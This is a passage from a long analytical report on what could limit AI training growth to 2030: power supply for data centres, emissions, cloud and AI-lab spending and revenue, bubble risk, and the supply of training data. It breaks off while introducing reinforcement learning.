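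Google has an unusually strong reason to make linked data centres work, because its computing power is spread across many sites. Epoch AI's estimates and projections from June 2026 suggest that 15 of its American sites would together have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents by that autumn, well above Colossus 2. The largest of them would have only about 310,000. Four of the sites, in and around Omaha, Nebraska, are within about 100 kilometres of each other and would together have about 510,000.

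## Electricity for AI data centres

If a developer trained a model with 10^29 FLOP on 29 million H100s, the chips would draw up to 49 gigawatts (GW), about as much as Britain uses at its peak. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so Epoch AI expects the largest training run of 2030 to need about 10 GW, which only the largest power plants produce.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

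Three things determine how fast the power needed for training grows:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

The power needed for training has grown more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient and longer runs spread the same energy over more days. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the American electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, estimates that training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Each year, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has increased 1.4-fold and the length of training runs 1.26- to 1.5-fold. If run length also grows 1.4-fold, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI found the same rate when it estimated power directly from the hardware that developers used.

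Epoch AI and EPRI expect training runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year until 2030, and efficiency to improve by 33% to 52% a year. If compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, power then has to grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. They project that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The 10 GW estimate in *AI in 2030* is based on the older, slower trend of 2.1-fold growth a year. The cluster that trained Grok 3 had a peak capacity of about 0.15 GW, and growth at that rate from early 2025 gives 10 GW in late 2030. The 16 GW projection assumes that developers who can no longer lengthen their runs will build bigger clusters, but they might accept slower growth in compute instead.

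The efficiency gains are uncertain. Cutting a training run's power demand from 49 GW to 10 GW requires chips five times as efficient as the H100. At the older trend of 1.28-fold improvement a year, this would take six and a half years, roughly in time for chips bought in 2029. But the B300 is only about 26% more efficient than the H100, so a run on B300s would need about 20 GW even with 8-bit training. To reach 10 GW, chipmakers would still have to double efficiency by 2029.

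### One run, all AI, all data centres

Forecasters measure power in gigawatts (GW) and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. A training run that draws 10 GW for 100 days uses 24 TWh, which is little energy on a national scale, but the run needs a very large power supply for those 100 days.

The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) projected in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that all data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, including 465 TWh in those built mainly for AI.

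| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (Epoch AI and EPRI) | 0.10–0.15 GW | 4–16 GW |
| AI capacity in the United States (Epoch AI and EPRI) | 5 GW | more than 50 GW |
| AI-focused data centres worldwide (IEA) | about 150 TWh, or 17 GW on average | 465 TWh, or 53 GW on average |
| All data centres worldwide (IEA) | 485 TWh, or 55 GW on average | 950 TWh, or 108 GW on average |

The IEA's newest figure for the electricity use of all data centres in 2030 is roughly 1,000 TWh, from its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep all their pledges (Evans, 2026, Carbon Brief).

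The April projection is the central one of four cases. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, and assumes that yearly shipments of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and suppliers overcome their shortages. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower and investment falls. The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for AI as the central case, but developers meet it with smaller, more efficient models. The IEA now considers fast growth before 2030 less likely than it did in 2025, because equipment shortages have worsened.

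### Why the forecasts differ so much

Small differences in yearly growth compound into large differences between forecasts. Epoch AI cites estimates that the power used for all AI is growing by 50% to 100% a year, which would multiply it about 8 to 32 times over five years. The IEA's forecast of a tripling implies growth of only about 25% a year. That would be a sharp slowdown, since the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025.

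The IEA's forecast is also hard to reconcile with the trend in chips. Epoch AI's trend implies 565 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. Even if all this capacity were five times as efficient as the H100, it would draw up to 190 GW. That is nearly twice the roughly 100 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI consider plausible for all AI in 2030, and more than three times the IEA's average of 53 GW. Data centres do not always run at peak power, but this explains only part of the gap. Either chip efficiency will improve much faster, or chip sales will slow, or the IEA's projection is far too low.

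Estimates of AI power capacity in 2025, the starting point for projections, differ. Epoch AI and EPRI put American capacity at 5 GW and assumed that this was half of the world's, which would make the global total 10 GW. But the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year would draw up to 34 GW if they were all running and no more efficient than H100s.

Lists of planned projects give the highest numbers and are the least reliable guide, because developers will not build everything on them. Large users of electricity, mostly data centres, had applied to connect 63 GW to the Texas grid by December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026, according to figures from the grid's operator, ERCOT, that the IEA cites. Texas's record demand is 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre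 electricity use will triple by 2030*.

### How a site gets its power

Most developers would rather connect to the grid. The grid operator first studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and what it would have to upgrade. In many places, the wait for a connection can last five to ten years, and a new transformer takes two to three years to arrive. A developer can build the data centre in under two years. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 GW, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that grid operators could connect up to 1,600 GW of this with more flexible rules and better use of existing lines.

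One such rule lets a site connect early if it agrees to draw less power from the grid when supply is short. The grid operator then does not have to build extra capacity to supply the site during the few hours of highest demand. During those hours the site can run on batteries or its own generators, or pause some of its computing. A site that paused completely for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its computing time, a small loss in exchange for connecting years earlier.

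Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection can burn gas on site. When xAI doubled its first Memphis cluster to 200,000 chips in 2025, it used gas generators until the grid could supply enough power. The IEA estimates that a site without grid backup needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. New gas turbines take around five years to arrive, and orders rose 70% in 2025. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity but are building only 5.6 GW, almost all of it in the United States, according to the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030.

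Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for turbines, and Epoch AI names them as one way to add power quickly. They need a lot of land. Panels average about a quarter of their peak output, so a site that draws 1 GW day and night needs roughly 4 GW of panels, plus batteries for the night. AI data centres need some batteries in any case, because their load can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second. The IEA expects these data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

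Technology companies already buy renewable power through long-term contracts that cover almost half of the sector's electricity use, though this power need not reach the data centres. Data centre companies have also signed agreements for small nuclear reactors, which grew from a total of 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later. The first of these reactors will not run until around 2030, too late to affect this forecast much.

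### Local opposition

People living near planned data centres worry about the environment and their electricity bills. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth $98 billion were held up or blocked, according to figures cited by the IEA. That money would pay for about 2 GW of AI data centre capacity.

How data centres affect other customers' electricity bills depends on the local grid. Where power is scarce, a large new user forces the utility to build plants and lines, and other customers may pay for some of them. A new user can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs if the grid has power to spare. Regulators can require data centres to pay for the upgrades they cause.

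A few governments have gone further than blocking single projects. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, though it has since invited applications for 0.2 GW. In China, developers have cancelled many projects, and senior officials have warned against building too many. Most governments still want data centres, and at least 37 American states had tax incentives for them in late 2025. So far, opposition has probably affected where and when companies build more than how much they build. It could hinder the largest sites more, because they are hard to move.

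### Whether power will stop the growth

Epoch AI's 2024 study ranked power as the first constraint training would meet, and many observers agree. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck. The queues for grid connections and the waits for turbines and transformers support this view.

The main reply is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so developers can pay more to get power sooner. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a 1 GW site costs about $0.9 billion a year. Over five years, that is about a tenth of the cost of building the site. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes around $9 billion, ten times the yearly electricity bill.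 A developer should therefore accept double or triple the normal price of power to avoid a long delay.

A rich company can get a gas turbine sooner by outbidding other buyers, but this helps the industry as a whole less because another buyer then has to wait. A turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive around the end of 2031, so the industry's gas power for 2030 will mostly have to come from turbines already on order or from smaller generators that can be delivered sooner.

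Evidence from 2026 fits this distinction. Colossus 2 very probably needs more than 1 GW. It would draw up to 2.6 GW if it used H100s, but its chips are newer. Epoch AI and EPRI had projected that the largest training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028, so a site big enough for that run existed about two years early. Satellite images showed that the capacity of large AI data centres had grown tenfold in two years, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

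Power and memory were both scarce across the industry in 2026. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. This is close to what the agency's central projection needs, so more electricity alone would not have allowed much faster growth. Once new memory plants open, power could easily become the tighter limit.

The 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite should eventually have a combined capacity of about 50 GW. A 10 GW training run would use a fifth of that, and no single company owns all the sites. A run of 4 to 10 GW by 2030, spread over several sites, looks achievable for a company that has already secured its power, but I would not expect a 16 GW run.

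### The emissions estimate

*AI in 2030* also estimates AI's future carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, but its figures are inconsistent. Its summary puts AI's share of the world's electricity in 2030 at 1.2%, while its detailed calculation puts it at 2.4%, or 640 TWh. It estimates emissions of 124 million tonnes, assuming 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, about the average for the world's grids. At that rate, 640 TWh would produce 256 million tonnes. The estimate of 124 million tonnes matches 310 TWh, which is 1.2% of Epoch AI's world total.

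Epoch AI probably mixed two scenarios. It assumes that AI used 10 TWh in 2023. From there, growth of a little over 1.6-fold a year gives 310 TWh in 2030. The 640 TWh figure comes from doubling every year, but doubling gives 640 TWh in 2029 and 1,280 TWh in 2030.

Epoch AI's world total is also too low. It starts from 23,000 TWh and reaches 26,300 TWh in 2030, while the IEA's figures are 28,200 TWh for 2025 and 33,600 TWh for 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The table shows what each amount of electricity would mean, and also includes the IEA's projection for AI-focused data centres. The last column uses Epoch AI's forecast of 38.7 billion tonnes for world emissions.

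| AI electricity in 2030 | Share of 26,300 TWh | Share of 33,600 TWh | CO2 at 400 g per kWh | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 TWh | 1.2% | 0.9% | 124 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| 465 TWh (IEA) | 1.8% | 1.4% | 186 million tonnes | 0.5% |
| 640 TWh | 2.4% | 1.9% | 256 million tonnes | 0.7% |
| 1,280 TWh | 4.9% | 3.8% | 512 million tonnes | 1.3% |

Epoch AI's lower bound of 0.03% assumes that AI runs entirely on solar power, at 40 grams per kilowatt-hour. This now looks unachievable. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China.

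The 70% rise in Kitson's title covers emissions from all data centres. It would bring them from the 180 million tonnes that Epoch AI gives for 2025 to about 306 million tonnes. If data centres use 1,000 TWh, that is about 310 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, using 465 TWh for AI would cause about 140 million tonnes, or 0.4% of world emissions. Making the chips and constructing the buildings would add to this. Epoch AI expects commercial flights to cause 2.5% of world emissions.

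## Investment and revenue

Developers have to buy the chips for a training run long before they earn anything from the model. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for the largest run of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, and considers investment the largest uncertainty in its forecast of training compute.

### What a cluster costs and what a model costs

The $200 billion is the one-time price of a cluster that its owner will use for years, so only part of it counts toward the cost of a single model. If the cluster lasts five years, a 100-day training run takes up about 5.5% of its life, or $11 billion of its price. Epoch AI likewise expects a leading model of 2030 to cost billions of dollars, up from hundreds of millions in 2025. The industry's yearly capital expenditure, nearly $1 trillion in 2026, is much larger because it also pays for the chips that serve users.

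To recover the cost of a $200 billion cluster over five years, the owner needs $40 billion a year before power, staff and profit. A 10% annual return for investors would raise that to about $53 billion. Electricity for a 10 GW cluster would add about $9 billion. The total of $62 billion is slightly less than Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The cluster could easily cost more than $200 billion. xAI's Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment. At that price, the 29 million H100-equivalents for a run of 10^29 FLOP would cost about $1 trillion. If computing per dollar keeps growing at its usual rate of 1.3-fold a year, the cost would fall to about $270 billion after five years. At the IEA's estimated cost per gigawatt, which includes the buildings, 10 GW would cost $400 billion to $500 billion.

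Recent evidence on prices is mixed. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026) reports two OECD estimates. Computing per dollar from the leading AI chips has grown 49% a year, which would make the cluster cheaper than $200 billion. But the quality-adjusted cost of AI data centre infrastructure as a whole has fallen only 20% since 2023.

### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build most of the large data centres. Their capital expenditure passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). This implies they spent about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). If spending grew at a steady rate between those years, the 2025 total was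 about $430 billion.

Investment totals depend on what is counted. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of almost $800 billion for 2026, which includes some leases and customers' advance payments. Not all of the money goes to AI. Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter.

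The four companies' total spending grew 1.84-fold in the year to the third quarter. This is close to the trend that Epoch AI extended, in which the hardware cost of the largest clusters had been growing 1.9-fold a year. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, more than Epoch AI estimates the largest cluster of 2030 will cost.

For 2027, the companies have promised only that spending will "accelerate", "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more". Analysts on average expect them to spend $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a summary of research by the investment bank Jefferies. That would be about 42% more than in 2026, a clear slowdown in growth. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. Supply, rather than money, sometimes limits spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by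 $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, estimated from the ratio of its revenue to those costs, were about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $5.6 billion in the second. OpenAI spent roughly $21 billion, excluding stock-based pay, and compute was probably the largest part.

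### Revenue against the trend

Epoch AI assumed that leading AI companies could keep tripling their revenue each year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Tripling in a year requires growth of about 32% a quarter. Both OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, though OpenAI's revenue fell just short of tripling over the full year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
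|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the year | 12-fold | nearly threefold |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its first public share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, mainly because of its costly short-term compute. It also took $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin in the table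 leaves out those charges and stock-based pay. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so it is a poor guide to the business's performance.

OpenAI loses far more on its operations. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but fell as a share of revenue from 150% to 109%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives the growth over the year. Newer models and sales to businesses helped growth recover in the third quarter after a slowdown, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

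Some of OpenAI's earlier revenue figures were unreliable. In October it reported annualised revenue (a year's revenue estimated from a shorter period) of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Quarterly results are more reliable, and $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year.

The two companies' combined revenue was $108 billion a year. Growth of only 1.7-fold a year would bring it to $500 billion by late 2029, so Epoch AI's projection of hundreds of billions now looks conservative. If revenue tripled every year until then, it would reach $2.9 trillion, which is hard to imagine without a very large change in how the world works.

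Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or 13 times its annualised revenue. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments outside that total. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which is enough to pay the $70 billion, but it will need continued growth and new customers to meet the later commitments.

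### Who pays

So far, most of the money has come from the cloud companies' older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing. But the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

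Some of the older businesses are also slowing. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the quarter, the slowest growth since Amazon began publishing the figure in 2022, and that its own online shops grew only 2%. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%, but some of its customers are AI developers spending investors' money, so this growth is not independent evidence that AI is profitable.

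Companies therefore borrow more, and they sign long leases that work much like debt. Meta will put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors provide the remaining $33 billion, and Meta will pay rent on the projects from 2028 and 2029. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码"烧钱"！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, roughly eight times as much as a year earlier.

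Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Amazon and Google, for instance, own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. The arrangement succeeds if the developer's users eventually pay enough. Otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer. The OECD warned in December 2026 that such circular financing could test the economy's resilience, according to 东方财富网's *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期 同时警告AI循环融资或将考验经济韧性* (2026).

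The stock market is the newest source of funding for AI developers. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also raising $26 billion privately. Together, the three sums total $182 billion, less than the four cloud companies spent in one quarter. Share sales on this scale can support a developer for a year or two, but they cannot replace the cloud companies' profits as a source of funding.

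### How a loss of confidence would spread

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its shares would fall, so it could raise less money by selling more of them. It would probably ask its suppliers to let it delay or reduce its commitments. The suppliers would then have data centres without a tenant and stakes in Anthropic that had lost value. Lenders would charge more for the next project, and companies would shelve some of their plans. Chip orders would fall, and the makers of chips and memory would postpone new plants. Because those plants take years to build, chips could stay scarce long after investors were willing to invest again.

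According to 冯, the OECD describes a similar chain of events, in which disappointing profits lower share prices, make financing more expensive and delay data centres. It also points to a risk for companies with large debts, which may use chips as security for loans. When a much better chip comes out, the old ones lose value and the companies can borrow less, even if demand from their customers has not fallen.

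Lenders were already more nervous in late 2026. According to the Jefferies research, the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds and the price of insurance against their default had both risen markedly. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after its third-quarter results but kept its spending plan for the year. A company with other profits can ignore its share price for a while, but OpenAI, which loses more than $10 billion a quarter, depends much more on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

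A crash would hurt the wider economy too. Bloomberg's analysts modelled a 20% fall in American shares, more expensive credit and a temporary halt to data centre investment, which together lowered world output by 1.3%, or $1.6 trillion, in the first year. The OECD found that a crash in AI shares combined with lasting high energy prices would cut world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026). Neither institution considers its scenario the most likely outcome.

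Chips already installed would still be usable after a crash, and they would be cheaper to rent. A developer with plenty of cash might even find it easier to assemble enough of them for a very large training run.

### What AI could be worth

Epoch AI estimates the value of AI by treating the economy as a large number of tasks. Americans could do about 34% of work tasks remotely, and Epoch AI assumes these are the tasks AI could speed up. It calculates that if AI doubled output in half of them, or 17% of all tasks, GDP would rise by 6% to 10%.

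The gain is smaller than 17% partly because tasks only partly replace one another. A software company that doubles its programming but not its sales work will not usually double its revenue. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when more of one kind of work easily makes up for less of another. If AI multiplies output by m in a share s of equally important tasks, total effective labour grows by this factor:

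[(1 − s) + s × m^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

(At σ = 1 the factor is m^s.) Suppose also that labour accounts for 60% of output and that the stock of buildings and machines stays the same. GDP then grows by the factor above raised to the power 0.6. For s = 0.17 and m = 2, this simplified calculation comes close to Epoch AI's range:

| How easily tasks replace one another | Gain in effective labour | Gain in GDP |
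|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (σ infinite) | 17% | 9.9% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 0% | 0% |

When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, better AI soon stops raising GDP. With σ = 0.5, GDP would rise by only 12% even if AI made output in those 17% of tasks unlimited, because people would still have to do the rest.

More modest progress would also be valuable. Epoch AI finds that doubling output in a tenth of remote tasks would add 1% to 2% to GDP, which it says is worth trillions of dollars. That is correct if the percentage applies to world output, which is about $123 trillion a year by Bloomberg's figures. But the 34% figure for remote work is American, and poorer countries have fewer remote jobs, so the global percentage may be lower. In the United States alone, the gain would be roughly $300 billion to $600 billion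 a year.

The model does not include dates, and Epoch AI itself doubts that companies could reorganise half of all remote work by 2030, even if the technology were ready. AI companies also won't collect the full value of their products, because competition forces them to pass much of it on to customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and the price of any given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year.

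GATE, an economic model that Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, supports far greater investment. They assume that a large enough training run could automate every work task. The reward would be so great that the best level of investment quickly rises above 10% of world output, or more than $12 trillion a year at today's level. This follows fairly naturally from the assumption, since wages make up more than half of the world's income. Real investors do not know how large the run would have to be, whether any run would be enough, or who would keep the profits.

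### Whether it is a bubble

Much about the boom looks like a bubble. Investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised revenue, suppliers finance their customers, and companies have signed 30-year leases to house technology that changes every few months. The four cloud companies were spending at a rate of $840 billion a year when OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $108 billion. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the cloud companies also use their chips to improve their own products and rent chips to thousands of other customers. But some of the rental income comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding it to those two companies' revenue would overstate what final users pay.

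The best evidence against a bubble is that customers want more AI than anyone can supply. Anthropic had a positive adjusted margin even while chip rents were rising. In a typical bubble, companies build capacity that goes unused. AI companies have not reached that point, but they could quickly if several years of orders arrived just as demand slowed.

The dot-com boom of the late 1990s shows that investors can be right about a technology and still lose their money. According to Epoch AI, companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in information technology in 1999, and online sales did not reach a similar level until about 2010. Despite the crash of 2000, the internet became as important as its enthusiasts had hoped.

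A ten-year wait for returns would be harder on AI investors than on those who funded optical fibre in the 1990s. The fibre that telephone companies laid then was still useful when demand caught up. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and network equipment, which it expects to last six years. If AI takes as long to pay off as online shopping did, most of the chips bought in 2027 will be scrap by then, and replacing them will require more investment.

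### Growth after 2027

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that companies' existing plans supported growth until 2028. After that, spending would become large even relative to the world economy. If the four cloud companies spend $1.04 trillion in 2027 and increase their spending by 42% a year, they will spend about $3 trillion in 2030, or 2.4% of today's world output. At the past year's growth rate of 84%, they would spend $6.5 trillion, or 5.3%. The world devotes about a quarter of its output to investment, including houses, roads and factories, so at the faster rate AI would take about a fifth of all investment. Savers would have to put far more into AI, or other industries would have to build less.

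A run of 10^29 FLOP requires far less than this. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, spending rises 42% in 2027 and then stays level, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the world would have about 300 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The run would need a tenth of them. If spending instead halved in 2028 and stayed there, the run would need 14%, a larger share than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The developer would have to devote that whole share to one model for 100 days. After a crash, few companies would have the money to do that, and the shareholders of some of those companies would not allow it.

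## Where the training data will come from

A training run of 10^29 FLOP would require data as well as chips and money. So far, most training data has been text that people wrote and put online. Epoch AI expects developers to use up most of this text soon, possibly before 2030, but thinks other kinds of data can take its place.

### How much text there is

Developers count text in tokens, and a hundred tokens make about 80 words of English. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later updated, estimated the stock from the size of the web. Google's search index covers roughly 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

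250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is low quality, and they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. A model can train on the good text several times, but it learns less from each pass, so they counted repetition as multiplying the stock by at most five. The two adjustments roughly cancel out and leave about 400 trillion tokens. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

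The training datasets of leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. If the largest had 30 trillion tokens in mid-2025, at that rate it would reach 300 trillion 2.3 years later (ln 10 ÷ ln 2.7).

| Usable stock | Years of growth from 30 trillion tokens | When one dataset would use it all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 1.2 | autumn 2026 |
| 300 trillion | 2.3 | autumn 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3.5 | start of 2029 |
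| 3,000 trillion | 4.6 | early 2030 |

New writing adds little to the stock of training text, since the text on the web grows by at most about 10% a year. Training on the same text more than once matters more, because without it the effective stock would be up to five times smaller and would run out up to 1.6 years sooner.

Developers also use up the available text sooner when they train small models on more data, which they do because small models are cheaper to run. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so a developer can make a model 2.2 times smaller and train it on 2.2 times as much text with the same compute. The model then gets about five times as much text for its size. Villalobos and colleagues consider this a reasonable choice and calculate that it would make the text run out about a year earlier.

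If the dataset trend continued, datasets would reach 4,300 trillion tokens by mid-2030, but a run of 10^29 FLOP would need only about 580 trillion by the rule of thumb that Villalobos and colleagues use, in which data grows with the square root of compute. If half of the run's compute went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would need about 410 trillion tokens, almost exactly their estimate of the usable stock of human text. So human text might be barely enough, if one developer could get nearly all of it and did not train a smaller model on more data.

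Private text could help in principle. Social media and messaging apps each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company has all of this text. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

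Some developers already seem short of good text. AGI-Signal's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) reports that AI companies have been buying used books in orders of up to a million, and that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. At 100,000 tokens per book, a million books would add only 0.3% to a 30-trillion-token dataset, so the companies presumably want them for their quality. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

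### Images, video and audio

Models can learn from pictures and sound once software has cut them into tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this could enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, which would delay the shortage by 2.3 years, to about 2030. Its 2024 study expected only a tripling, which would delay it by 1.1 years. Villalobos and colleagues counted the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and did not think this was enough to prevent a shortage. The estimates differ so much partly because there is no natural way to convert a minute of video into an equivalent amount of text.

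It is also unclear how much a model learns from a token of video. A long recording of a street may contain millions of tokens but little that would help with chemistry. In 2025, models still did worse than people on visual questions simpler than the text questions the models could answer. Developers have good reason to train on more video to fix this, but they may stop well before using it all.

### Text written by models

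Models could easily generate the volume of training data needed. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output can get worse.

Suppose one sentence in a thousand in human-written text is about a particular rare disease. If a model writes 1,000 sentences in the same proportions, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences will learn nothing about it, and neither will any model trained on the second one's output. Over several generations, the unusual cases disappear and errors accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) connects it to a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of the web pages published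 since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

The damage comes from replacing human text with AI text, so developers can avoid most of it by keeping the human text and adding AI text to it. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. Developers can also keep their copies of the older web, which AI has not affected.

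Training on model output can even improve results if the output comes from a better model. Developers routinely train small models on the reasoning of large ones. They can also have a model rewrite a document, for example as questions and answers. This gives the new model another way to learn the same facts but adds few new ones, so I would count it as a better kind of repetition. For the new model to surpass the one that produced its training data, the developer needs outside information about which outputs are right.

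### How reinforcement learning makes data

Reinforcement learning gets that information from an automatic check. A typical round starts with a problem whose answer a computer can verify, such as a sum or a bug to fix. The model attempts it, say, 16 times. A separate program compares each answer with the correct one, or runs the repaired code, and scores the attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

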